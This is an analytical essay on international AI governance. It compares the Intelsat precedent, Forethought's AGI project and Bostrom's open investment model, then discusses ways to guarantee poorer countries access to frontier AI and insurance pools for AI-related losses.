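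Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that the United States could have built the Intelsat satellite system alone. The US government chose to work with partners because a shared system that served poor countries would be a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. It also expected that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly serving only rich countries. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology and negotiated as a bloc instead.

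The resulting interim agreement appears in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each member had a percentage, called a quota, that set both its votes and its share of the costs, which the members first estimated at $200 million. Negotiators based the quotas on telephone traffic. The formula favoured the United States because it also counted long-distance domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii and Guam. The original list gave the United States 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. (Forethought puts the opening American share at 60.1%.)

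COMSAT cast the American votes and managed the system for everyone. It prepared the budgets, recommended types of satellite and chose contractors. The members' committee had to approve its fee and every contract above $500,000. Members' companies could use inventions from this work without paying royalties, but only for the satellite system.

The United States could win ordinary votes alone. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed 12.5 percentage points of the vote from other countries. Those countries held 39 points in total, so blocking a decision took more than 26.5. Britain, France and West Germany had 20.6 between them, too few to block one by themselves. If a dispute over budgets, contracts, launches or the main type of satellite lasted sixty days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so the United States could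 then pass the decision with their support even if all of Europe objected.

New members reduced everyone's quota, but they could take no more than 17% in total, which kept the American share just above half. This dilution made it harder for the allies to block decisions, because the extra requirement stayed at 12.5 points while the number of non-American votes grew. If new members had taken the full 17%, opponents would have needed about 75% of the non-American votes to block a decision, up from 68%.

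The allies accepted these terms partly because the United States had promised to renegotiate them. According to Forethought, both sides expected the American technological lead to shrink, and the United States was willing to give up later influence for a quick agreement and control over early choices. It got the satellites it wanted, which stay above the same point on Earth and suited poor countries because they work with cheaper ground stations. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached global coverage in 1969.

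The talks on permanent terms began that year and produced so many competing proposals that a committee had to narrow them down. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise in 1970, and delegates agreed on a text in May 1971. The agreement came into force on 12 February 1973, three years later than planned, according to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). Entry into force required approval from two-thirds of the members, holding two-thirds of the quotas, so the United States could have blocked the new terms, but it accepted them.

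The new agreement capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system. COMSAT lost its role as manager after a transition that ended in 1979. Every country had one vote in a new assembly, but a separate board, with seats based on investment, ran the organisation from day to day. Each member invested in proportion to its actual use of the system, and all users paid the same rates for the same service.

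These uniform rates helped poor countries but also helped end the arrangement. Competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries, and the uniform rates meant it had to cut them in poor countries too. Rich members no longer wanted to support this, and after the Cold War the United States had less reason to use satellites to win over poor countries. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Although the satellites had worked, the favourable terms for poor countries depended on rich members' continued support.

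### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies this model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The author tentatively favours such a project, but calls the note a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

Nine countries would found the organisation: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to the chip supply chain. The proposal doesn't include Taiwan among the founders, to make it easier for China to join. China, other countries and companies could become members later by buying shares, but only countries would vote.

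The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and investors could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Founders would pay in proportion to their shares. The organisation would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the system. Its training runs would be perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be.

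Members would also agree to ban frontier training outside the project, though the draft treaty makes this a licensing rule. A member would need the organisation's approval to train any model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> calculations, and would have to accept inspections to check that the model couldn't do much to automate AI research. Countries outside the organisation would have to follow a similar rule to stay in good standing, and those that broke it would lose all trade in AI products. This is meant to give the project enough of a lead to slow down or pause when its systems become dangerous.

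### What could a minority block?

With 52% of the shares, the United States could win every ordinary vote. For major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, the main proposal requires two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block such a decision. But the draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes, which gives founders other than the United States much less protection.

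If every share carried a vote, opponents would need more than 33.3% of the votes to stop the United States. The other founders have 15%, so they would need at least 18 more percentage points from later investors and countries in good standing.

The other founders' position gets worse if companies buy many of the shares, because company-owned shares have no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, countries would hold at most 77 voting points. The American 52 would then be 67.5% of the vote, just over two-thirds, so the United States could release the weights, exclude a country or amend the treaty without any ally's support. It could do the same from the first day if unsold shares didn't count in the total. The other founders should therefore insist on the consent rule, which would protect them better than a few extra shares.

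Forethought adds physical safeguards. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them without two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the United States would need five others to unlock the weights.

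This protects the weights best when nobody is using them. A data centre normally has to decrypt a model to run it, and a host that controls the building could then try to copy it. The host could also try to disconnect the kill switches. If each founder could shut everything down alone, even the smallest could threaten to do so to get its way. In a milder version, each country would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own.

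### Buying shares instead of signing a treaty

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a model that needs no new international organisation. AI companies would sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world, including rivals of the host country, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The host government would still regulate the companies but would promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. There could be several competing companies or a single one with official support.

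Anyone with access to the American stock market can already buy shares in Alphabet or Meta, but owning part of a company doesn't always give investors much control over it. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote, others ten and others a thousand. If founders held 0.1% of all shares, each with a thousand votes, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have slightly more than half the votes. Bostrom says that these numbers are only an example and that control, like ownership, should ideally be spread widely. He also suggests reserving the shares with more votes for citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI, which would give governments a reason to adopt such rules.

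Owning shares also doesn't guarantee access to the AI. If Malaysia's pension funds had owned part of Anthropic in June 2026, they would have kept their shares, but the American order would still have cut off Malaysian users. Bostrom acknowledges that a host government may restrict sales abroad, and that rivals such as China may therefore continue their own projects even if they own shares. He thinks a stake in the profits might make those projects a little less urgent.

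### What would a poor country get?

Forethought's plan would give poor countries free shares in the project. It would set aside 10% of the shares for countries in good standing, with half split equally between them and half divided according to population. If 190 countries qualified, one with 20 million people would get about 0.04% of the shares. If the project made $1 trillion a year, that stake would bring in nearly $400 million a year, or about $19 per person. Most poor countries could easily meet the main condition, which is to refrain from frontier training, because they can't afford it.

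But they would have very little say. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board, and even India's free share would be about 0.9%. The organisation would also decide who was in good standing, and under the draft treaty the United States might be able to decide that alone.

Under open global investment, the same country would have to pay for its stake. A 0.04% stake in a company worth $1 trillion would cost $400 million, which a poor government might need for schools or clinics. Bostrom replies that charities, religious organisations and sovereign wealth funds could buy shares on behalf of people too poor to invest. That would help if rich donors paid, but no government or donor would have to, and the countries that most need a stake are the least likely to have a sovereign wealth fund. His model does offer poor countries a clearer property right, because a country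 would keep its shares even if Washington decided it was no longer in good standing.

### Objections to both plans

Both plans could concentrate power. Forethought's project would have few or no competitors and an American majority. The author lists abuse of power among the main worries, along with slow decisions and bureaucracy, but replies that allies would demand checks because each would fear being dominated by the others, and that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators. However, allies can demand checks only before they join, and the draft treaty gives them weaker checks than the main proposal does.

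Open investment avoids a monopoly if several companies compete. In the single-company version, governments could hinder the company's rivals and waive competition law so that it could buy them. Bostrom takes no position on which is better. Competition limits each company's power but makes it harder for any of them to slow down for safety.

Another objection is that a government may not keep its promise to leave a very valuable company alone. Bostrom agrees that investors have reason to worry, especially if an AI company makes enormous profits, employs few people and is blamed for job losses. He suggests spreading data centres across several countries, writing the government's promises into laws and treaties, and giving influential people at home and abroad a stake in the company. He argues that property rights are better tested than a new international body would be. This is a good argument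 against outright seizure, but a government can get most of what it wants through export controls and security orders without taking any shares. Influential shareholders might also use their power to oppose safety rules that would reduce their profits.

Many people will also object to giving the rich more votes over a technology that affects everyone. Bostrom replies by asking what the realistic alternative is. He compares the options using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide and 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. The first figure is probably too low for voting power, because it ignores founders' extra votes. The second may also be too low, because it assumes that all Americans would have equal influence over their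 government's project. We therefore can't infer much from the comparison about who would be in control, but public ownership by the United States alone would exclude 95.8% of the world's people.

### Hold-up and exit

A member's bargaining position can weaken once it has spent money it can't recover. Partners who wait until then can demand better terms, which is known as hold-up. Suppose Large hosts the laboratory and Middle has spent $12 billion helping to build it. Access is now worth $4 billion a year to Middle, which pays $1 billion a year towards running costs. If Middle would lose everything by leaving, Large could raise the charge to almost $4 billion a year and Middle would still stay, although it would never recover its $12 billion.

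Now suppose Middle had the right to leave with a copy of the model and enough machines to get $2 billion a year of value from them. If Large then charged more than $2 billion a year, Middle would leave. Middle might never use this right, but having it would save Middle up to $2 billion a year.

Governments sometimes break promises about what happens after a project succeeds. After the Second World War, the United States denied Britain the bomb despite Roosevelt and Churchill's written agreement to continue full atomic cooperation. Britain's scientists took their knowledge home, but the production plants were in America.

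Existing exit rules mostly protect the project from members who leave. ITER's members can withdraw only after ten years and still owe their share of the construction costs, while the host can't withdraw at all. Under Intelsat's interim agreement, a country could leave on three months' notice, but it had to pay its share of contracts already signed. The UK Foreign Office's text of the agreement includes no refund for a country that left, and the remaining members took over its quota. A country could instead transfer its stake to another if the committee agreed, which in practice required American consent. Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause.

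If leaving is too easy, a member could take the model and abandon its partners just before costs rise or profits arrive. A fairer rule might require a departing member to pay for commitments it has already approved, but let it keep its own machines and a copy of any model it helped pay for. An outside arbitrator could set a price for assets that the members can't divide. If the host broke the agreement, the others could leave without paying more. Shareholders in Bostrom's model can leave more simply by selling their shares, but the price will probably have fallen already if buyers fear the treatment that made the seller leave.

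Members can also reduce the risk of hold-up by paying in stages, so that the host never holds more than about a year's worth of their contributions. Staged payment suits frontier AI quite well because the chips and models need replacing often.

Dividing custody of the model can protect them further. If Large, Middle and Small each held part of the key and all three parts were necessary, Small could hold up the others by refusing to use its part. If any two parts were enough, no country could act alone, but two could still exclude the third. Keeping working copies in both Large and Middle would protect them better than a divided key, because Middle could carry on if Large seized its own data centre, but each additional copy would give thieves another target.

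A copy of the current model is also little help if the host controls what members need to build the next one. Intelsat's members owned their satellites jointly, but they depended on American rockets. In 1965 the US government prohibited launching non-Intelsat communications satellites from American soil, and Europe had no launcher of its own until Ariane in 1979.

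## How can countries that build no frontier AI be guaranteed access to it?

A country that owns part of a joint model has some claim to use it, but most countries will never own part of one. They will get frontier AI from an outside supplier, usually an American or Chinese company. Most already have access, since the leading chatbots work almost everywhere, but the loss of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how quickly access can end. A guarantee is useful only if it holds when the supplier or its government wants to cut off access.

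Price and poor infrastructure also keep people from using frontier AI. Dennis and colleagues note that ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month worldwide in January 2025, so a year's subscription cost at least 20% of the average annual income in low-income countries. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access, and only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

### Sharing inputs or finished systems

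Dennis and colleagues distinguish three kinds of benefit: money, development resources and finished AI systems. A country with money can buy the other two, but only if someone is willing to sell them.

Development resources are compute, skilled people, data and knowledge of how to train models. They suit a country that wants AI for its own languages, crops or diseases. But each is of little use without the others; for example, chips sit idle if nobody knows how to use them.

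Donors can share compute by setting up a common pool or by paying for time on a cloud provider's machines. Some providers rent out bare hardware, which suits experts who want to build something new. Others include ready-made tools, so a small team can concentrate on its application. Cloud time appeals to donors because they can increase, reduce or withdraw it as needs change, but this also makes it a weak guarantee of access.

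Training engineers gives a country skills that nobody can withdraw, but it loses those skills if the engineers move abroad. Only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there in 2022. Without good local jobs, a training programme may therefore mostly help foreign employers. Poorer countries could also earn something in return for their data. Under one proposal, a public trust would license data to developers and collect a percentage of the revenue.

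Countries that receive finished AI systems avoid the cost of developing them. Governments can subsidise access, as donors do with vaccines for poorer countries, or companies can charge less where incomes are low. So far the sums have been tiny. The US Export-Import Bank approved nearly $8 million of finance for foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023. If companies charge less in poorer countries, customers in rich ones can disguise their location to get the lower price. The seller can still end the service, whether access is subsidised or discounted.

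### Four forms of access

A commercial service requires the least from its users, who need only a device and an internet connection because the developer supplies the chips and engineers. The developer can also monitor for misuse and close criminals' accounts, but it can cut off a government ministry just as easily.

A country can reserve compute by contracting for a fixed amount of chip time, often in a foreign data centre. It can run any model it has the right to use, so if it loses access to one developer's models, it can use the compute for others. It still needs a model, engineers to run it and a host that honours the contract.

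A developer could also install a closed model on machines inside the country. Patient records could then stay there, and a broken undersea cable wouldn't interrupt the service. But the developer might keep a remote off switch, refuse to renew the licence or stop sending updates. The country would also have to guard the weights against theft.

With open weights, nobody can cut the country off, but nobody can recall the model from a criminal who has removed its safeguards either.

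| Form of access | Who can cut it off? | What does the recipient need? | Misuse risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial service | The developer or its government, within hours | Devices, internet and enough electricity to run them | Lowest, since the developer can monitor use and block accounts |
| Reserved compute | The data centre's owner or host government | A model, engineers and a good connection, but little electricity at home if the chips are abroad | Moderate, since the owner can refuse a customer but may not see what it runs |
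| Closed model hosted in the country | The developer, if it keeps a switch or withholds updates | A secure data centre, steady electricity and engineers | Moderate to high, since a thief or the host government could copy the weights |
| Open weights | Nobody, for copies already downloaded | Chips, steady electricity and engineers, or a company that supplies them | Highest, since users can remove safeguards and nobody can withdraw the model |

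These entries are judgements, and the risk depends at least as much on the model as on the form of access. An open model that translates tax forms is less dangerous than a monitored service that can break into power grids. A country can also combine forms of access, for example by using the best commercial service every day and keeping an open model on reserved chips in case it loses the service.

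### Apertus, a model served from several countries

Apertus is a working example of such a backup, though it isn't a frontier model. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. According to Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025), the developers trained it on text in more than 1,500 languages and published its weights, training data and code.

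Public AI, a non-profit project, runs a free website where people can use Apertus without running it themselves. For the first month, it arranged over 115,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 160 chips running continuously, on 20 clusters in at least five countries. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* explains that software sends each question to a machine with spare capacity, whichever country that machine is in. If one host left, the others could keep the service running with less capacity.

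The costs were modest. According to Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026), the Zurich part of the service ran on three servers with eight A100 chips each, which cost about $124,000 in computing credits for three months. The team planned for about 2,500 simultaneous users. At full load, three such servers draw roughly 20 kilowatts plus cooling, which a diesel generator can supply. For a model of this size, a poor country is more likely to struggle with unreliable power and a shortage of engineers than with the amount of electricity needed. Public AI later added machines that run models the size of the smaller Apertus on ordinary Intel processors, without AI chips.

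Larger models need far more hardware because their parameters have to fit in the chips' memory. At two bytes per parameter, the larger Apertus takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on two 80-gigabyte chips. A model with a trillion parameters, compressed to one byte each, would need at least thirteen such chips to store a single copy, and answering users' questions would take additional memory.

Public AI says the website attracted more than 15,000 users in its first week, and Cudo Compute's *Scaling sovereign inference for national AI initiatives* reports that more than 20,000 people used the larger model within weeks. Both organisations helped provide the service and have an interest in its success. Even if the numbers are right, they only show that many people tried the service around its launch, not how many kept using it.

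Wider use is harder to measure. People had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. One organisation can download the same files many times, so the project's own count of at least 70 outside deployments is more informative. The Swiss canton of Ticino, for example, has decided to use Apertus to translate administrative documents. Its migration office benefits most, since it handles sensitive papers in several languages. Singapore's SEA-LION project has adapted the model for South-East Asian languages. The Swiss company Proton is adding the latest version to an assistant with millions of users, some of whom will send the developers feedback (Moneycab's *Proton will Apertus in seinen KI-Assistenten integrieren*).

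Apertus's main weakness is its quality. Some users called it unusable soon after the launch, and Swissinfo reports that version 1.5, released in July 2026, still does poorly on important tasks. The project's community lead replies that Apertus is a foundation for others to adapt and was never meant to rival ChatGPT. That is a fair defence, but a government that lost access to a frontier model and switched to Apertus would still notice the drop in quality.

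In the Taipei Times, Jacob Taylor and Joshua Tan present Apertus as a new kind of international cooperation, built on shared infrastructure instead of slow negotiations and treaties. Doing without a treaty probably helped Public AI start quickly, but it also means that nobody is entitled to the service. Donated computing time and advertising subsidies support the free access, and Hugging Face, a platform that also offers the service, warns that pricing and availability may change. Amazon, an American company, supplied the Zurich machines. Several independent hosts run Apertus, but none of them promises access to people who only use the website. Anyone with a downloaded copy and a suitable computer is better protected.

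### Current AI's public option

Current AI, a non-profit organisation launched in Paris in February 2025, aims to offer a free public alternative to commercial AI. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) announced $400 million in funding from the French government, Google, Salesforce, the MacArthur Foundation and others. The organisation's nine partner countries include Chile, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, so poorer countries have been involved from the start.

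*Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that France provided €100 million of Current AI's funding, roughly a quarter of the total. By July 2026 Current AI had only just begun spending. It hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years, or $500 million a year. That would pay for about one training run a year on the scale of Grok 4's and nothing else, so Current AI has sensibly begun by assembling existing open models and tools.

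Its first product, Alpha Chat, is an experimental chatbot that runs on Apertus. Current AI and its partners built it in seven weeks (EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*), and they also have a second version, 0.2 (AI Potluck's *Make AI Yours*). Users can delete their data with one click and see which tools the chatbot uses during a conversation. Alpha Chat is still a prototype, far from a service that a school system could rely on for years. Current AI can serve people who can't pay because its funders don't expect a financial return, but this also means the funders have no commercial reason to keep funding it.

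### How much do a few months matter?

Some open models are better than Apertus, and many of these are Chinese. In late 2024, Epoch AI found that the best open models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test. In October 2025, using an index of many tests, it estimated the average lag at about three months. That estimate predates Fable 5, which one user judged to be five or six months ahead of the best Chinese open model. It also excludes systems that companies have not released to the public, so the full gap may be wider.

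A country without a large data centre is further behind the frontier because it can't run the biggest open models. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a single high-end gaming graphics card matched the performance of frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

For schools, a delay of this length may hardly matter. An AI tutor that explains fractions well in January will still explain them well in July. A pupil who has never had a tutor will probably gain much more from getting one than from getting a newer version. Schools also need time to train teachers and check the tutor's answers, so constant upgrades could be a nuisance.

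Cyber defence is different because the defender has an opponent. Suppose a tax office's software has 100 hidden flaws, of which the newest model can find 60 and a model six months older can find 40. If the tax office has only the older model and repairs everything it finds, an attacker with the newer one may still find 20 ways in. The tax office may be able to find those 20 in six months, but by then the attacker may already have used them.

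Countries without the newest model get some protection from those that have it. If an American company finds and repairs a flaw in a common web browser, users everywhere can install the repair. But nobody abroad is likely to inspect the software that a country's tax office has made for itself. Open models may also lag frontier models most in cybersecurity, as Kimi K3 did in the American and British assessment. A country could therefore reasonably use open models for its schools and seek guaranteed frontier access only for the teams that defend its most important systems.

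### A reserve of nuclear fuel

Countries that depend on imported nuclear fuel face a similar danger. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites worldwide, keeps a fuel reserve for them at a plant in eastern Kazakhstan. The reserve holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough to fuel one large reactor. The IAEA owns the uranium, and Kazakhstan provides the site.

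Donors paid $150 million for the reserve, enough to buy the uranium and run the site for about 20 years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered $50 million in 2006 on condition that governments contributed another $100 million. The United States gave about $49 million and the EU up to €25 million. Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates gave $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. The uranium arrived in 2019, thirteen years after the first offer.

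A country can buy fuel from the reserve when a disruption has cut off its supply and it can't get any on the market, from another government or in any other way. It must have an agreement that lets inspectors check all its nuclear material, and the IAEA must have found no diversion of that material and have no unresolved inspection dispute with the country. The buyer pays the market price in advance so that the IAEA can refill the reserve. It can't enrich the uranium further, or pass it on without permission.

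The IAEA's governing board agreed on these criteria beforehand, and the agency's head applies them to each request. Member states therefore don't have to vote during a crisis, when a supplier's allies might block a release. Countries also keep the right to make their own fuel. This mattered because some developing countries feared that rich ones would use the reserve to keep them dependent, and six board members abstained when the board approved the reserve in 2010.

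An AI reserve could copy the uranium reserve's agreed criteria, neutral owner and advance payment. But stored uranium stays useful for decades, while a stored AI model may be no better than free alternatives within a few months. Developers would have to keep adding new models, so a hostile government could gradually make the reserve useless by stopping the deposits. If developers deposited only models that were at least six months old, the reserve might contain nothing better than what anyone can download.

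A reserve of models would also have to respond faster than the IAEA's uranium reserve. Power stations usually refuel every one to two years, which leaves time to apply for the uranium, pay for it and ship it, but a hospital that depends on an AI service may need a replacement the same day. The IAEA's ninety tonnes can help only one or two countries, whereas an AI reserve could copy a model for fifty at once. Those countries would all need chips to run it, so the reserve would have to keep computing capacity as well. Uranium alone is not enough either, because a factory still has to turn it into fuel rods that fit the buyer's reactor.

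### What would an enforceable guarantee contain?

Suppose Ghana wants an American developer to guarantee AI access for its hospitals and cyber defence team. The agreement would have to define the service in a way that still makes sense as AI improves. It could promise "a model no more than three months behind the best one sold to American hospitals" rather than "access to Fable 5", which would soon be worth little. The agreement would also need to specify how many requests Ghana could make, how quickly the developer must answer them, and at what price.

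Sometimes the developer will have a good reason to suspend the service, such as a newly discovered flaw that helps people build weapons. The agreement could allow this for a week or two, provided that the same restriction applied to American customers. This condition should apply to the government's order as well as to who actually loses access. Otherwise, the June order would have counted as fair, because Anthropic shut off Americans too.

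A neutral official should use agreed criteria to decide, within a set number of hours, whether an interruption triggers the backup. Ghana would also have to meet conditions, such as protecting the system from theft, keeping records of how its agencies use it and letting inspectors check those records. If one clinic broke the rules, the developer should be able to suspend that clinic's access without cutting off every hospital in the country.

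No court can force the United States to restore access, so the backup has to be somewhere Washington can't easily stop it. Ghana could keep an open model on its own machines and reserve computing time in two other countries. If running costs stayed close to those in Zurich, capacity for 50,000 people to use a model like Apertus at once would cost about $10 million a year. Several countries could share that cost and much of the capacity, but only if they didn't all expect to need it on the same day. Staff would also have to practise switching to the backup, because an untested one may fail when they need it.

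A near-frontier backup for the cyber defence team would be much harder to arrange. The developer would have to leave a recent closed model with a neutral keeper and replace it every few months, and the US government would have to permit this. It might allow this for a model that reads X-rays, but it is least likely to do so for one that finds software flaws, even though being a few months behind does the most harm there.

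## Which AI losses could countries insure together?

If a faulty AI system wipes a country's land registry, the country needs money to recover, which a guarantee of access doesn't provide. A group of states could agree in advance to share such losses, but this works badly when many members suffer losses at once.

### The arithmetic of a pool

Suppose a state has a 10% chance each year of losing 100 to an AI failure. Its expected loss is 10 a year, but in any year it loses either nothing or 100. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically fall from the average, is 100 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 30.

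If ten such states split all their losses equally, each still loses 10 a year on average, because sharing a loss doesn't prevent it. But each member's loss varies less from year to year. Its standard deviation becomes

σ × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

where σ is the deviation for one state alone (30), n is the number of members, and ρ is the correlation between any two members' losses. A correlation of 0 means that the losses are unrelated, and 1 means that they always strike together.

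| Members | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 13.1 | 22.2 | 30 |
| 100 | 3 | 9.9 | 21.3 | 30 |

Adding members helps a lot when losses are unrelated, but much less when they are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, a pool of every country would still have a deviation of about 21.

The pool also needs enough cash to pay claims. If ten members each pay 10 at the start of the first year, the pool has 100, enough to cover one member's loss. Even if losses are unrelated, two or more members will suffer one in about 26% of years, so the pool needs reserves or a lender. If losses are fully correlated, all ten members would lose 100 at the same time, leaving the pool 900 short.

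### When some members are riskier than others

Now suppose half the members have a 20% chance of losing 100 and the other half have a 5% chance. The fair premium, which equals the expected loss, is 20 for a risky member and 5 for a safe one. If everyone pays a flat 12.5, the pool breaks even on average, but each safe member subsidizes a risky one by 7.5.

A safe member may still join if it is worried enough about losing 100 to pay two and a half times the fair price. But if half of the safe members leave, the average loss among the remaining members rises to 15, and the premium has to rise too. More safe members then leave, until only risky ones remain and each pays 20. This is called adverse selection: when all members pay the same, high-risk members tend to join and low-risk members tend to leave. The risky members lose their subsidy and have fewer partners to share losses with.

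Charging each member its fair premium would solve this problem, but the pool has to know what that premium is. Insurers have long records of hurricanes but very short ones of AI failures. A government also knows much more than the pool about how well it has maintained its hospitals' software.

Fair premiums can be hard for poor countries with weak defences to afford. Richer members that want to help could openly pay part of a poor member's premium, instead of hiding the subsidy in a flat rate. The cost would then fall on countries that had agreed to bear it, and safe members would have no reason to leave.

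### Which losses fit?

In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) borrows a scheme that sorts risks by complexity and by how quickly someone has to respond. Simple harms with clear victims are the easiest to insure, and large insurers are already testing policies that cover false answers from chatbots. Complex harms that build up slowly, such as environmental damage, are the hardest. Tran warns that AI risks don't stay in one category, because an error in one model can spread to many products built on it.

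Local service failures suit a pool best. If a scheduling system in one country's hospitals breaks down, the other members' hospitals probably keep working, and its health ministry can calculate the cost. Private insurers could often cover such failures without help from other governments, so a pool would be most useful to countries with weak insurance markets. Cyberattacks that hit one member at a time also suit a pool.

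In a widespread outage, the number of suppliers matters more than the number of members. Suppose that five of the ten states rely on one AI company and five on another, and that each company has a 10% chance of an outage that cuts off all its customers. If the outages are independent, the deviation is about 21, the same as in a pool of two. Adding another hundred members, split evenly between the same two companies, wouldn't reduce it. The pool could limit its payments for any single outage to stay solvent, but members would then get less when they needed the money most.

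Job losses caused by AI are a poor fit for this kind of insurance because they would develop over years, affect many countries, and be hard to distinguish from jobs lost to a recession or to trade. A pool could in theory work very well if it included the countries that own the AI companies, since they would probably be gaining income while others were losing it, and their gains could pay for the others' losses. But as with the AI prize in the earlier example, a country that already expects to gain has little reason to sign.

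Some catastrophes, such as AI crippling banks and power grids on every continent, would leave no insurer solvent. If humans lost control of AI completely, there might be nobody left to pay claims or receive them.

### The Caribbean pool

The Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility (CCRIF) has sold disaster insurance to governments since 2007. According to the World Forum of Catastrophe Programmes' *Natural Catastrophes Insurance Cover Individual System Summary Updates* (2026), CCRIF had 39 members in July 2026, including 19 Caribbean and 4 Central American governments. Most of the others are water and electricity companies.

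CCRIF sells parametric insurance, which pays according to measurements of the event instead of an inspection of the damage. It feeds data such as wind speed into a computer model, and a policy pays out if the modelled loss is above an agreed threshold. This allows CCRIF to pay within 14 days. Each government chooses its level of cover and pays a higher premium for more, and every member renewed its policies in 2024/25, according to CCRIF's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025).

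That year the members paid about $62 million in premiums, and CCRIF paid out $122 million, mostly because of Hurricane Beryl. It could afford this because it has reserves and buys its own insurance, called reinsurance. For Caribbean hurricanes and earthquakes, CCRIF was responsible for the first $34 million of the year's claims and reinsurers for the next $201 million. Grenada's government received $44 million after Beryl, about 24 times the $1.83 million it paid to renew its cover for 2025/26, as reported in WEE FM's *Grenada Renews Disaster Risk Insurance With CCRIF SPC*.

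CCRIF, a disaster insurance pool for Caribbean and Central American governments, issued policies for 2024/25 with a combined limit of about $1.27 billion. It had arranged to cover only about $412 million of claims, a third of that limit, through its own funds and reinsurance. This is reasonable because no single storm or earthquake can ruin every member from Bermuda to Panama. If the members of an AI pool all relied on the same model, one failure could hit them all, so the pool would need to hold far more money for the same amount of cover.

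Even a successful payout may be small compared with the damage. Hurricane Melissa caused more than $9 billion in damage in Jamaica in October 2025, according to the Jamaica Observer's *CCRIF describes Hurricane Melissa as “most defining event” of 2025* (2026). CCRIF paid Jamaica $91.9 million, about 1% of the damage. The government received another $150 million from a catastrophe bond, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The bond paid in full because the storm's path and central pressure met the agreed conditions, according to the World Bank (2025).

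The Inter-American Development Bank's *Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa* puts all the country's emergency funds and credit at about $1.08 billion, including a later $415 million from the International Monetary Fund. That is at most 12% of the damage. CCRIF says it was never meant to cover all losses. Its purpose is to get cash to governments before slower money for rebuilding arrives.

### When the trigger misses the damage

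Malawi paid $4.7 million to insure its 2015/16 farming season with African Risk Capacity (ARC), an insurance pool the African Union set up in 2012. A severe drought followed and 6.7 million people were short of food, but ARC decided that no payout was due, as the charity ActionAid recounts in *The wrong model for resilience*, published on ReliefWeb.

ARC's model had assumed a different crop from the one farmers were mainly growing. Once ARC corrected this, the drought did trigger the policy, according to the trade publication Artemis. Malawi was due $8.1 million, about $1.20 for each person short of food. Intelligent Insurer's *African Risk to pay-out $8m for drought after risk model is recalibrated* reports that ARC had to approve the government's spending plan before paying. Climate Home News' *G7-backed insurance ‘too little, too late’ for Malawi drought, report finds* reports that the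 payout came nine months after Malawi declared an emergency.

Insurers call this danger basis risk, meaning that the formula may pay too little for a real disaster or pay when little has happened. ARC has paid Malawi since then, including $11.2 million in August 2024 (ABC News' *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought*), but that payment came five months after the government declared an emergency. One of Malawi's policies for the following season was designed to pay earlier, based on forecasts, according to the Southern African Times.

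An AI pool might pay a member whose public services have been offline for more than 12 hours. This would be quick to check, but it would miss a system that keeps running and miscalculates pensions for a year. It would also be easier to cheat than hurricane insurance that pays out based on air pressure, because a government could delay restarting its own computers. The pool could instead pay only when the supplier's service fails in several countries at once, which no single member could fake, but pools are worst at handling such correlated losses.

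Donors help make disaster insurance affordable. World Bank grants pay part of CCRIF's reinsurance costs, and the German development bank KfW has helped pay premiums for Malawi and Zambia, according to Capacity4dev. Canada and the World Food Programme paid for extra CCRIF cover on condition that the resulting payouts went to vulnerable people. After Hurricane Beryl, $4.55 million of the money Grenada received went to them.

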